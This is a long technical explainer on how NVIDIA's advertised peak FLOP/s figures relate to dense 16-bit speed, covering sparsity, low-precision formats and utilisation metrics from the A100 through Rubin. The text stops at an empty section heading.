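# The gap between marketed and dense peak FLOP/s on AI accelerators

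## How far is the headline FLOP/s figure above dense 16-bit speed?

An AI accelerator is a processor for neural network arithmetic, which is mostly the multiplication of large matrices. Its speed is usually measured by its peak FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations it could perform per second if every arithmetic unit were busy on every clock cycle. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or one multiplication of numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation, so a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two. One TFLOP/s is 10^12 operations per second, and one PFLOP/s is 10^15.

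A chip has many peak FLOP/s figures, depending on how many bits each number uses and whether the maker counts multiplications by zero that the hardware skips. The headline figure is the largest one the maker advertises. For the A100, which the dominant maker NVIDIA launched in 2020, the headline figure was twice the dense 16-bit peak. For Rubin, which NVIDIA sells now, it is 12.5 times the dense 16-bit peak.

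### Where a peak figure comes from

Peak FLOP/s is the number of arithmetic units, times the operations each completes per clock cycle, times the clock speed. On NVIDIA's chips, the units that matter for AI are the tensor cores. An ordinary core works on individual numbers, whereas a tensor core multiplies two small matrices and accumulates the result in a single instruction, according to NVIDIA.

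The technical note *peak FLOPS* works the sum through for the H100, the A100's successor. In 16-bit arithmetic each tensor core completes 512 multiply-and-add pairs per cycle, or 1,024 operations. There are four tensor cores in each of the chip's 132 streaming multiprocessors (the repeating blocks that make up the processor), so 528 in all, and the clock runs at 1.83 GHz:

528 × 1,024 × 1.83 × 10^9 ≈ 989 × 10^12, or 989 TFLOP/s.

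Even the most conservative peak on a spec sheet is an upper limit, because it assumes an optimistic clock speed. NVIDIA notes in its A100 material that the peaks assume the boost clock, the chip's maximum speed, which is 1,410 MHz. For a standard supercomputer benchmark, however, NVIDIA has calculated the A100's peak from 1,305 MHz, the speed the chip could sustain within its power limit. The boost-clock peak is about 8% above what the chip could sustain on that benchmark.

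Speed also depends on precision, the number of bits per value. FP16 and BF16, the two common 16-bit formats, divide their bits differently between range and fineness, but tensor cores run both at the same rate. FP8 and FP4 use eight and four bits. NVFP4 is NVIDIA's 4-bit format, in which each block of 16 values shares a scale factor and the whole array shares another. Values with fewer bits need less circuitry and less data movement, so a tensor core can process more of them per cycle. In Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, each multiprocessor completes 4,096 multiply-and-add pairs per cycle in 16-bit formats, 8,192 in FP8 and 16,384 in FP4 (NVIDIA, 2024).

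Each of those rates doubles if the maker quotes it as sparse. A dense figure includes only multiplications the chip performs, even those by zero, while a sparse figure also includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. From the A100 to Blackwell, NVIDIA's sparse figures assume 2:4 sparsity, a pattern in which at least two of every four consecutive values are zero. *peak FLOPS* points out that the chip does no extra arithmetic in the sparse case and only finishes sooner. NVIDIA called the sparse numbers "effective" TFLOPS in its A100 material, which is accurate enough, but the numbers have sometimes been quoted without that word.

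### The spec sheets, from the A100 to Rubin

The table gives peak TFLOP/s per GPU (graphics processing unit). The last column shows how much of the ratio comes from using fewer bits and how much from counting skipped zeros.

| Chip | Dense BF16 | Headline figure | Format of the headline | Ratio | Precision × sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (Ampere, 2020) | 312 | 624 | Sparse FP16 or BF16 | 2 | 1 × 2 |
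| H100 SXM (Hopper, 2022) | 989 | 3,958 | Sparse FP8 | 4 | 2 × 2 |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 2,500 | 20,000 | Sparse NVFP4 | 8 | 4 × 2 |
| GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2,500 | 20,000 (15,000 dense) | Sparse NVFP4 | 8 (6 dense) | 6 × 1.33 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 50,000 | Sparse NVFP4 | 12.5 | 8.75 × 1.43 |

Every entry comes from NVIDIA's own pages, but several have to be calculated. For the A100, NVIDIA lists the dense and sparse figures, 312 and 624 TFLOP/s, side by side. The same datasheet has figures as high as 2,496 trillion operations per second, but those are for 4-bit integers, so they are not FLOP/s. For the H100, NVIDIA lists the sparse BF16 figure of 1,979 TFLOP/s, which has to be halved to get the dense speed.

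NVIDIA's BF16 figure for the GB200 has to be halved twice to get the dense speed of one GPU, because it covers two GPUs and assumes sparsity. NVIDIA lists the two-GPU "superchip" at 40 PFLOP/s in NVFP4 and 10 PFLOP/s in BF16, or 20 and 5 per GPU. We can tell that the 5 is a sparse figure because the FP8 speed in the same specifications works out to 10 PFLOP/s per GPU, and an NVIDIA technical article on Blackwell Ultra lists Blackwell's FP8 speed as 5 dense and 10 sparse. Dense BF16 is therefore 2.5 PFLOP/s per GPU. The B200, a slightly slower version of Blackwell for ordinary servers, has a dense BF16 speed of 2.25 PFLOP/s.

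Published figures for the GB300 conflict. When NVIDIA announced the chip, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300* gave its FP4 speed as 15 PFLOP/s dense and 30 sparse, following the usual rule that sparse is double. But NVIDIA's technical article gives 15 dense and 20 sparse, and its product page lists 1,080 PFLOP/s dense and 1,440 sparse for a rack of 72 GPUs, which is the same per GPU. Blackwell Ultra raised dense FP4 speed by half but did not change the sparse peak, so a reader who followed only the headline figure would see no improvement. On the page for its DGX version of the same rack, NVIDIA also mislabels 720 PFLOP/s of FP8 as "without sparsity", although that is 10 per GPU, the sparse value in its technical table.

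From the A100 in 2020 to Rubin, the headline figure grew 80-fold while dense BF16 speed grew 12.8-fold, so the ratio between them grew by a factor of 6.25. As the last column of the table shows, this increase came entirely from shorter number formats, whose boost to the headline figure rose from 1 (no boost) to 8.75. Sparsity, which counts skipped zeros, still inflates each headline figure, but its boost fell from 2 to 1.43.

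Going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers would ordinarily raise peak speed by a factor of 4, because each halving of the format doubles it. Rubin gains more than twice that. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that NVIDIA doubled the width of the tensor cores for FP4 and FP8 but not for BF16. Each of Rubin's 224 multiprocessors completes 32,768 FP4 multiply-and-add pairs per cycle at 2.38 GHz, which gives the advertised 35 PFLOP/s dense. Chu and colleagues interpret the design as a bet that most training and inference (the running of finished models) will move to the shorter formats. If they do, dense BF16 speed will become less relevant to how the chip is used, though it remains the only measure that all five chips share.

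The same ratio holds at the scale of a data centre. NVIDIA specifies a "100 MW AI factory" with 40,000 Rubin GPUs and lists its peak speed as 2 ZFLOP/s (2 × 10^21 operations per second) for NVFP4 inference and 160 EFLOP/s (0.16 ZFLOP/s) for 16-bit arithmetic.

### How the labels changed

NVIDIA has changed how it presents peak FLOP/s with almost every generation, and the changes have not always reduced disclosure. The A100 datasheet is very clear, giving the dense figure first and the sparse figure second, with an asterisk and the words "With sparsity".

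NVIDIA's H100 documents differ in whether they list dense speeds. In a technical article at the chip's launch, NVIDIA (2022) listed dense and sparse speeds side by side, in preliminary round numbers. The February 2023 datasheet lists only sparse speeds, with the footnote "Shown with sparsity. Specifications 1/2 lower without sparsity." The current H100 product page also lists only the sparse figures. Both the datasheet and the product page give 989 teraFLOP/s as the sparse speed for TF32, a format for less demanding 32-bit work. A reader could mistake this for the dense BF16 speed, which is also 989 teraFLOP/s but isn't listed.

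In *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, written for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) called quoting FLOP/s with 2:4 sparsity the first rule of "Jensen math", after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The rule turns the H100's 989 dense TFLOP/s into 1,979. In the same article, they mistook a sparse figure for a dense one. They described Rubin's 50 PFLOP/s as dense when the chip was only on a roadmap, and NVIDIA's product page now marks that figure as sparse.

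With Blackwell, NVIDIA resumed listing some dense figures. OpenZeka's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, a reseller's copy of the GB200 specifications, gives a single FP4 figure, the sparse 40 PFLOP/s per superchip. NVIDIA's page now lists FP4 as "40 | 20", with the dense figure on the right, but still gives only one number each for FP8 and BF16. This reverses the order on the A100 datasheet, which put the dense figure on the left.

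For Rubin, NVIDIA changed how it labels its speeds. It lists 50 PFLOP/s for "NVFP4 Inference" and 35 PFLOP/s for "NVFP4 Training", and footnotes on its page identify the first figure as sparse and the second as dense. In another Rubin datasheet, hosted by the hardware supplier PNY, only the training row has a footnote mark. The two figures differ because NVIDIA assumes sparsity for one and not the other, but a reader who saw only the row names would reasonably suppose that Rubin is faster at inference than at training.

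The meaning of "sparse" has also changed somewhat. Chu and colleagues report that Rubin replaces the fixed 2:4 pattern with adaptive compression, which finds and removes zeros as the data stream through. They say that how close a program gets to 50 PFLOP/s depends on how many zeros there are.

Rubin's product page gives a dense BF16 figure and labels it as dense, which the H100 and GB200 pages did not. This makes the Rubin page clearer on its own, but comparing it with the GB200 page is misleading. The BF16 row lists 10 PFLOP/s for the GB200 superchip and 8 for the Rubin superchip, although Rubin is 1.6 times as fast at dense BF16.

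### Comparing a sparse figure with a dense one

More often the mismatch flatters the newer product. At Rubin's launch in January 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported, NVIDIA promised 50 PFLOP/s of NVFP4 inference per GPU, five times the speed of the GB200. Five is 50 divided by 10, and the 10 is Blackwell's dense figure. SiliconANGLE (2026) printed the same pair, 50 against "up to 10 petaflops", with neither label. The like-for-like gains are smaller:

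| Rubin against GB200, per GPU | PFLOP/s | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse NVFP4 against dense NVFP4 (the "5x") | 50 against 10 | 5 |
| Dense against dense, NVFP4 | 35 against 10 | 3.5 |
| Sparse against sparse, NVFP4 | 50 against 20 | 2.5 |
| Dense against dense, BF16 | 4 against 2.5 | 1.6 |

Against the GB300, the chip that Rubin actually follows, the dense NVFP4 gain shrinks again, to 2.3.

NVIDIA has an argument for its version. The old 2:4 pattern required developers to set half of a model's weights to zero, at some risk to accuracy, so few would have run Blackwell at its sparse speed. Adaptive compression leaves the non-zero values alone and needs no changes to the model. If it works as promised, the realistic comparison for someone upgrading is Rubin with compression against Blackwell without sparsity. Chu and colleagues set out this reasoning and expect the new method to be adopted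 far more widely than the old one, but they add that many engineers are sceptical and that the 50 PFLOP/s may prove to be "purely marketing". The "5x" is best read as an upper bound that assumes there are enough zeros in the data.

NVIDIA has been more careful in the past. In 2022, it said the H100 had about six times the compute of the A100, comparing 2,000 dense TFLOP/s with 312 dense TFLOP/s. The H100 figure was for 8-bit numbers and the A100 figure for 16-bit, but NVIDIA said so and broke down the gain: 22% more multiprocessors, twice the work per multiprocessor, another doubling from FP8, and a clock about 1.3 times as fast.

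Outsiders with no motive to exaggerate also compare dense figures with sparse ones. A table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists the older B200 at 2.25 PFLOP/s in BF16 and 4.5 in FP8, and the newer B300 at 5 and 10. The B200 figures are dense and the B300 figures are sparse, so Blackwell Ultra appears to be more than twice as fast in both formats. At the higher power setting of the GB200 and GB300, NVIDIA's figures for the two generations are identical in both formats.

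The effect compounds over longer periods. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023), written for NVIDIA, describes a talk in which the company's chief scientist, Bill Dally, explained a 1,000-fold rise in single-GPU inference performance over ten years. He attributed a factor of 16 to simpler number formats, 12.5 to more complex instructions, 2.5 to better manufacturing and 2 to sparsity. Formats and sparsity together account for a factor of 32, leaving about 31 for everything else. A later version of the slide from that talk, in a presentation hosted by the National Academies, shows a 5,000-fold rise over 12 years and also lists the contributing factors. It starts from a chip with 3.94 TFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic and ends at the B200's 20,000 TFLOP/s, which is Blackwell's sparse 4-bit peak.

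### Dividing by the wrong peak

Engineers who train large models track model FLOP/s utilisation (MFU), the speed that the model's own arithmetic achieves divided by the chip's peak, to see how much of the hardware they are wasting. A BF16 training run that achieves 400 TFLOP/s on each H100 has an MFU of 40% against the dense peak of 989 TFLOP/s, 20% against the 1,979 on the datasheet, and 10% against the FP8 headline of 3,958.

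Dividing by the sparse peak instead of the dense one halves a training run's measured utilisation, which can make a good result look like a fault. The Kempner Institute, an AI research centre at Harvard, uses the H100's dense peak of 989 teraFLOP/s in its training software and offers rough bands for reading the result. A run that reaches 40–55% of that peak is well tuned. Below 25%, "something is wrong", and the engineer should look for stalled processors or slow communication. The cloud company Lambda cites 38–43% for the pretraining of Meta's Llama 3 405B. Measured against the sparse peak, the same run would score about 19–22%, low enough to suggest a fault.

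This mistake occurred in PyTorch Lightning, a widely used training library that computes utilisation automatically from a table of peak speeds. In May 2026, Devesh-Maheshwari pointed out in *Fix FLOPs inconsistency and add using_sparse_model flag* that the table held dense peaks for two versions of the H100 but sparse ones for a third version and for the H200. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak arithmetic speed, so if a user moved a job from one to the other and it ran at the same speed, the reported utilisation would have halved. The proposed fix stores dense values for all of them and has users state whether their model is sparse, with a warning if they do not.

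Planners can make the opposite error. If a team applies a sensible 40% utilisation to the datasheet's 1,979 TFLOP/s, it will plan for about 790 TFLOP/s per chip, and its dense training run will take twice as long as expected.

### What other makers quote

Unlike NVIDIA, Qualcomm normally quotes dense figures for its phone, laptop and car processors, according to its *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (TOPS are trillions of operations per second, usually on integers). A processor with 50 dense TOPS could be marketed as having 100 sparse TOPS if it supported the 2:4 pattern, so Qualcomm advises buyers to ask whether a figure is dense or sparse and what precision it applies to. The advice is sound, though Qualcomm has an interest in giving it because it competes with firms that quote the larger number.

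Google's training library MaxText measures utilisation on the company's Trillium chip against a single peak of 918 TFLOP/s and gives no sparse peak. For the MI355X, AMD removed the hardware for structured sparsity in its 8-bit, 6-bit and 4-bit MX formats, in which blocks of values share a scale factor. Chu and colleagues say it did so to save space on the chip. The MI355X therefore has only a dense peak in those formats, and the comparable figures are Rubin's 35 PFLOP/s and the GB300's 15 PFLOP/s, not their higher figures of 50 and 20.

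## Can real workloads use the speed-up from 2:4 sparsity?

Some real workloads can use the speed-up, but few do. NVIDIA's chips run a matrix multiplication at nearly twice the dense speed when half the values in one matrix are zero in the right pattern. However, language models usually lose accuracy when developers zero out half of their weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and even a model that stays accurate speeds up by much less than a factor of 2 overall. On Rubin, NVIDIA applies the pattern to numbers that the model computes as it runs, so developers no longer have to alter the weights. No one has independently tested that approach yet.

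### How the hardware skips half the work

Most layers of a neural network multiply their inputs by a matrix of weights. To make the matrix 2:4 sparse, a developer goes along each row in groups of four and, in the simplest method, sets the two weights closest to zero in each group to exactly zero. This is called pruning. Take the weights [0.9, −0.1, 0.05, −0.7] and the inputs [1, 2, 3, 4]. In full, the group contributes

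0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 − 0.7 × 4 = −1.95.

Pruning removes −0.1 and 0.05, which leaves

0.9 × 1 − 0.7 × 4 = −1.9.

The result changes by about 2.6% and takes half as many multiplications.

Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues (2021), the NVIDIA team that introduced the method, describe how the chip takes advantage of this. Software stores only the two surviving weights, each with a 2-bit index of its position in the group (0 and 3 in the example, counting from zero). At 16-bit precision, this shrinks the group from 64 bits to 2 × 16 + 2 × 2 = 36 bits. The tensor core uses the indices to select the matching inputs, the first and fourth, and does two multiplications instead of four.

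The chip can skip the zeros with little overhead because the pattern is so regular. If the zeros could fall anywhere, it would have to look up the position of each remaining weight, and its memory reads would be scattered. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks with 95% of their weights removed at random-looking positions ran little faster than the originals, and sometimes slower. The drawback of a fixed pattern is that a group with three important weights still loses one of them. The chip also gains nothing from a third zero in a group, because it still stores and multiplies two values.

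### What pruning does to accuracy

In 2021, results from Mishra and colleagues suggested that networks could use 2:4 sparsity with little loss of accuracy. They trained each network normally, pruned it once, and then repeated the entire training run from the surviving weights, keeping the pruned weights at zero. This roughly doubles the amount of training but needs no tuning. Across 20 image classifiers, none lost more than 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, and ResNet-50, a standard test case, went from 76.1% to 76.2%. The language model BERT-Large scored 91.9 on a question-answering test both with and without sparsity.

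The compact classifier MobileNet v2 was an exception. Its accuracy fell from 71.55% to 69.56%, and recovered only when the team reordered the columns of its weight matrices before pruning, so that large weights were less likely to share a group. Some image generators also got worse. BERT-Large kept its score only because the team repeated its pretraining, the long first phase on general text. Today that phase is by far the most expensive part of building a large language model, so developers would much rather prune a finished model and retrain it little or not at all.

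Results without full retraining are much worse. *Compression Trinity* (Mozaffari, 2026), a University of Toronto doctoral thesis, compares two standard ways to shrink the language model Llama 2 7B after training. The original model averaged 54.61% on a set of tests. Storing its weights in 4 bits instead of 16 reduced the model to a quarter of its size and lowered the average to 53.63%, while 2:4 pruning reduced it to about half its size and lowered the average to 48.62%. Most developers who want a cheaper model will therefore reduce the number of bits first.

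2:4 pruning may hurt reasoning more. Shao, Hao and colleagues report in *SlideSparse* that it cut the reasoning accuracy of a Qwen3 language model from 54% to 15%. Removing only two weights in every eight preserved accuracy, but the hardware doesn't support that pattern, so they split each block of eight into smaller 2:4 groups, which it does support. Each group holds two of the six remaining weights, so a block needs three groups. A dense block takes as long as four groups, which limits the speed-up to 1.33x.

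Mozaffari's remedies also reduce the speed-up. One prunes only part of each weight matrix, for a speed-up of up to 1.38x. Another adds small correction matrices that restore much of the lost accuracy but require extra arithmetic.

### Why a whole model gains less than 2x

2:4 sparsity speeds up only the multiplications it applies to. If these take 60% of the run time and become twice as fast, the new run time is 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.7 of the old one, an overall speed-up of 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43x.

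Cong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RT-Lynx*, measured this dilution in image-generation models at Alibaba. They pruned activations, the intermediate values that a model computes from its input, instead of weights. Single matrix multiplications ran up to 1.88 times as fast, the layers that contained them 1.43 to 1.55 times as fast, and the whole image generator about 1.2 times as fast, which implies that those layers took up roughly half of the run time. The test hardware favoured sparsity, because skipping arithmetic helps more on a chip whose arithmetic is slow relative to its memory. They used NVIDIA's H20, a version of Hopper with much slower arithmetic than the H100. In one test, an ordinary dense multiplication on the H20 ran at only about 133 TFLOP/s.

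*Samoyeds* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gain, up to 1.58x over vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. It also describes the accuracy loss from this kind of pruning as negligible, which is hard to reconcile with the results above. The models tested were mixtures of experts, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of many sub-networks. With a fast attention routine switched on, the expert layers took more than 80% of the run time in most of these models, so a larger share of the run time could be sped up. But the system also removes whole strips of weights and avoids some copying of data, so 2:4 sparsity accounts for only part of the 1.58x.

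When a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, the chip usually spends longer reading weights from memory than multiplying them. Pruned weights can still help because they take up less space. At 16-bit precision, each group of four weights shrinks from 64 bits to 36, which allows a speed-up of up to 1.78x. The limit at 8 bits is 1.6x. This gain comes from moving less data, so it would be the same on a chip that had no faster sparse arithmetic, provided the chip could unpack the weights quickly.

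### Why training is harder

Training a layer takes three matrix multiplications of about the same size. The first uses the weights to compute the layer's output. The second uses them again, with rows and columns swapped, to pass the error back to the previous layer. The third combines the error with the layer's inputs to calculate how the weights should change, and doesn't use the weights themselves.

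Swapping a matrix's rows and columns can break the 2:4 pattern. Suppose every row of a 4 × 4 block keeps its first two weights and loses its last two. Each row satisfies the rule, but the first two columns have no zeros, so they violate it when they become rows. A developer can prune the matrix so that both its rows and columns follow the pattern, but this removes more weights or restricts which ones can stay.

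Mozaffari's training method applies the extra pruning only in the second multiplication and adds correction matrices in the last 1% of training. It trains models up to 1.25 times as fast. Even if the three multiplications were the only work, doubling the speed of the two that use weights would make training only 1.5 times as fast. It is hard to get around this limit by sparsifying the error signals. When Mozaffari sparsified them in a small GPT-2 model, training broke down within a few iterations.

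### The silicon reaches the advertised figure

Still, at least one chip has reached its sparse peak in tests. NVIDIA rates the GB10, the small Blackwell chip in its DGX Spark desktop computer, at 500 TFLOP/s dense and 1,000 sparse in NVFP4. *GB10 really does hit ~1 PFLOP NVFP4 (2:4 sparse)*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, reports one owner's measurements of about 511 TFLOP/s dense and 1,014 to 1,022 sparse. Other owners ran the same program and measured 973 to 1,008 sparse at normal clock speeds.

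The program was a microbenchmark, a test of only one part of a chip. It kept all its numbers next to the tensor cores and issued multiplications back to back, so the chip never had to wait for memory. Real matrices don't fit next to the tensor cores. With one of NVIDIA's optimised libraries, the same owner got at most about 375 TFLOP/s from a full dense NVFP4 multiplication, and attributed the shortfall to memory.

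Ordinary chatbot use falls even further below the peak. The owner considered a language model that uses 3 billion weights per token and writes 120 tokens per second. At two operations per weight, that is about 0.7 TFLOP/s, or 0.14% of the dense peak. A higher peak would make no difference to this user. The owner estimated that the chip would need to serve about 450 such streams at once before arithmetic became the bottleneck. Long prompts also keep the tensor cores busy, because the chip can process many of their tokens in parallel.

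### Who uses it

Chu and colleagues at SemiAnalysis write that programmers "basically ignored" 2:4 sparsity because it was not useful, and blame the loss of accuracy, especially at low precision. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), also at SemiAnalysis, say in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* that "nobody used it" because it required pruning and retraining the model. These are analysts' judgements without usage data. "Nobody" is also too strong, since Red Hat (2024) described new routines that let vLLM run 2:4 sparse models in FP8 on Hopper chips. However, developers of the tools that prepare compressed models for vLLM have since moved to remove their sparse formats, because they say vLLM will stop supporting 2:4 sparsity.

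Chipmakers' decisions are better evidence, because circuitry costs money. AMD removed structured sparsity from the MI355X's low-precision formats, and NVIDIA raised only the dense FP4 speed of the GB300. Chu and colleagues interpret both decisions as responses to programmers' lack of interest. NVIDIA would probably have raised the sparse speed too if many customers had been running sparse FP4 models.

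Researchers who work on sparsity, and have reason to want it adopted, also say it is not widely used. Cong and colleagues report "limited adoption in production systems". *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues, 2025), a survey that also covers other kinds of sparsity, calls its potential "largely untapped". The survey gives more hopeful reasons for this than SemiAnalysis does. It argues that companies have been racing to release accurate models and have put off worrying about the cost of running them, and that too few performance engineers have worked on the problem.

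### Rubin applies the pattern while the model runs

NVIDIA addresses the pruning problem by making activations sparse instead of weights. This should work better because Cong and colleagues found that most activations in their image models were close to zero, while weights were spread out in roughly a bell curve. When they applied 2:4 sparsity to the image model Qwen-Image without any repairs, pruning weights raised its error score from 21.98 to 51.63, while pruning activations raised it only to 35.85. Pruning activations still clearly reduced quality, but they eliminated the loss by rescaling the surviving values and training a small correction.

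Activations differ for every input, so the chip has to select the values to keep each time, which can use up the time saved. Cong and colleagues found that existing software spent up to 59% of the sparse run time selecting and packing these values, and that for some smaller matrices the sparse version was slower than the dense one. Their own routine reduced the overhead to below 10%. Rubin supports the compression step in hardware.

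NVIDIA's main example is attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. In its article on the Rubin architecture, NVIDIA describes the steps as follows:

1. The chip compares tokens by multiplying two matrices, called Q and K, at dense speed. This gives a score for each pair of tokens.
2. It compresses the scores to the 2:4 pattern, keeping two in each group of four and recording their positions.
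3. It applies softmax, a function that turns scores into proportions that sum to 1, to the survivors only.
4. It multiplies these proportions by a third matrix, V, at sparse speed. The output is an ordinary dense matrix, so the rest of the model doesn't need to change.

It is plausible that the discarded scores often don't matter, because softmax weights each score by its exponential. If four scores are 5, 1, 0 and 4, the two lowest account for less than 2% of the group's total weight. But if all four are equal, dropping two discards half the weight. Since the first multiplication stays dense, doubling the speed of the second makes the pair at most 1.33 times as fast, apart from any time saved in softmax.

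This differs from the February 2026 SemiAnalysis account by Chu and colleagues, in which Rubin skips only values that are already zero. By July, SemiAnalysis had published a different account by Ibarra and colleagues, in which the chip keeps two of every four activations and sets the other two to zero. The later account matches NVIDIA's article and is probably right. It also undermines the main defence of NVIDIA's "5x" comparison with Blackwell, which relied on non-zero values staying intact.

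Ibarra and colleagues say that the sparse multiplication runs at twice the dense rate, but Rubin's sparse peak is only 1.43 times its dense peak. NVIDIA's article doesn't explain the difference.

In July, Ibarra and colleagues complained that NVIDIA had published no accuracy data, and noted that discarding half the attention scores was "not obviously free". NVIDIA has since presented some accuracy data at Hot Chips 2026, a chip-design conference. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the company said that the chip skips near-zero values throughout the model, not only in attention, and that most models need no changes or fine-tuning. Users have to turn the feature on with a flag. NVIDIA showed results from real hardware in which a Qwen3.5 language model scored about the same on several benchmarks with and without sparsity. It also showed two nearly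 identical portraits from Qwen-Image, one dense and one sparse, which ServeTheHome called "just one handpicked data point".

The benchmark results are encouraging, but they come from the company that sells the chip and cover a model it chose. They also seem at odds with Cong and colleagues' finding that Qwen-Image needed repairs before it could work with sparse activations. The two teams may have pruned different layers or used different rules for choosing which values to keep, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

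### Tests on Rubin systems

Independent testers have had little time to test Rubin systems, since deliveries were due to begin only in the autumn of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*. The public results so far show large gains over Blackwell, but none isolates the effect of sparsity.

The cloud company CoreWeave reported that a Rubin rack produced up to 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 rack. Its list of the major optimisations it had switched on included NVFP4 but not sparsity, and Ibarra and colleagues also concluded that its results did not appear to use sparsity. They pointed out that the tenfold figure relied on GB200 results from 2025, with year-old software. Rubin's lead over the GB300 with July 2026 software was about 2x at ordinary speeds and peaked at about 4x when each user received around 200 tokens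 per second. Rubin seems to have achieved these gains with dense arithmetic, helped by much faster memory.

In October, vLLM (2026) announced support for Rubin and reported 7.8 times the GB200's throughput per GPU on a benchmark of AI agents. The announcement's list of highlights repeats NVIDIA's "5x" figure for NVFP4 and mentions attention and matrix multiplication routines tuned for Rubin, but it does not mention 2:4 sparsity for activations.

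Rubin first appeared in the MLPerf benchmarks in November. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, announced more than 10 times the previous generation's throughput per watt on agent workloads. A result like this combines the effects of memory, networking, number formats and software. Measuring what sparsity adds would require running the same model on the same Rubin system with sparsity on and off, and publishing the speed and accuracy of both runs.

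## When does lower precision amount to more computing?

Lower precision amounts to more computing when the result is as good as it would have been in 16-bit arithmetic. FP8 meets that condition well enough that developers now widely use it for training. FP4 comes close if the most sensitive layers stay in higher-precision formats, but those layers keep training runs well below the FP4 peak. FP4 also makes trained models much cheaper to run, but part of that saving comes from storing and moving less data, which FLOP/s figures don't measure.

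### Why fewer bits give more operations

A chip multiplies two binary numbers much as a person does long multiplication, by multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other and adding the results. Two 8-bit numbers need 64 one-digit products and two 4-bit numbers need 16, so halving the length cuts the part of the circuit that computes these products to about a quarter. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) reports that, on an older manufacturing process, a 32-bit integer multiplier takes up 3,495 square micrometres and an 8-bit one takes up 282, about a twelfth as much. The energy per multiplication falls from 3.1 to 0.2 picojoules.

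Moving data takes far more energy than multiplying it. In Dally's figures, reading one 32-bit value from main memory takes 640 picojoules, over 170 times as much as a 32-bit floating-point multiplication. The energy needed to move data falls only in proportion to the number of bits. Tensor cores also add up their products in 32-bit arithmetic, however short the inputs are. The fixed width of the additions and the slower savings on data movement are probably why halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's peak speed rather than quadrupling it.

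Chipmakers have come to depend on this doubling. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, calculated that the B200 has only 14% more 16-bit FLOP/s per unit of silicon area than the H100. Most of the B200's gain over the H100 came from using twice as much silicon and from lower-precision number formats.

### The FP8 and NVFP4 formats

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size, and a fraction that sets its exact value within that range. FP8 comes in two layouts, each with one sign bit. E4M3 has four exponent bits and three fraction bits, and its largest value is 448. E5M2 has five exponent bits and two fraction bits, which gives it a wider range but coarser steps.

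The 4-bit layout, E2M1, has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit. It can represent only these values:

0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6.

Few real weights would fit this grid directly, so NVFP4 needs scale factors. According to NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), each block of 16 values has an E4M3 scale, and the whole array has a 32-bit floating-point scale. The block scale adds 8 bits to every 16 values, so each value takes up 4.5 bits instead of 4.

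Suppose that a block contains 3.0, −1.1, 0.35 and 0.1, that its other twelve values are no larger than 3.0, and that the array-wide scale is 1. The conversion works like this:

1. Divide the largest value by 6, the top of the grid, to get the block's scale: 3.0/6 = 0.5.
2. Divide every value by the scale: 6, −2.2, 0.7 and 0.2.
3. Round each to the nearest value on the grid: 6, −2, 0.5 and 0.
4. To recover the numbers, multiply by the scale again: 3.0, −1.0, 0.25 and 0.

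The largest value is unchanged, −1.1 is off by 9%, 0.35 is off by 29%, and 0.1 becomes zero. One unusually large value therefore makes the other 15 in its block less accurate, because it forces a coarser scale on them.

Blackwell chips also support MXFP4, an industry-standard 4-bit format with the same peak speed as NVFP4. Each block of 32 values shares a scale, which must be a power of two. If the largest value in a block were 3.1, the ideal scale would be about 0.52. NVFP4 can use a scale close to that, but MXFP4 normally rounds it up to 1, which leaves the format's two largest values, 4 and 6, unused in that block.

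### Checking Dally's thousandfold gain

The four factors in Dally's breakdown of a thousandfold gain in ten years multiply to exactly 1,000. His chart runs from 3.94 trillion operations per second on NVIDIA's K20X to 4,000 trillion on the H100, a ratio of 1,015.

But the chart starts with 32-bit arithmetic and ends with the H100's sparse FP8 peak. The gain is about 500-fold if the endpoint is the H100's dense FP8 speed, and about 250-fold if it is the chip's dense BF16 speed.

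The factor of 16 for formats is close to the saving in multiplier energy, which is 15.5-fold in Dally's own figures, even though going from 32 bits to 8 is only a fourfold reduction. Yet the H100 runs FP8 only twice as fast as BF16. Tensor cores combine shorter formats with complex instructions, so the line between the two is partly a matter of judgement, and a comparison with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic captures both gains at once. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by the research group Epoch AI, found that the H100 was about 15 times as fast in FP16 as in ordinary FP32. The report gives the shorter format as only part of the reason, since NVIDIA had probably optimised the chip for such formats.

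### The case for counting the gain in full

There is a good argument for counting low-precision operations as full operations. Sixteen-bit arithmetic was once considered low precision, but analysts now count a BF16 operation as a full operation because models trained in BF16 work well. If developers train and serve equally good models in FP8 or FP4, a chip that uses those formats to finish the job in half the time has, for its owner's purposes, twice the computing power.

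*Quartet* (Castro, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that low precision can be worthwhile even if it does the model some harm, because a developer can spend the time saved on a larger model or more training data. On this view, the right comparison is between the best models that each format can produce for the same budget.

### Training in FP8 and FP4

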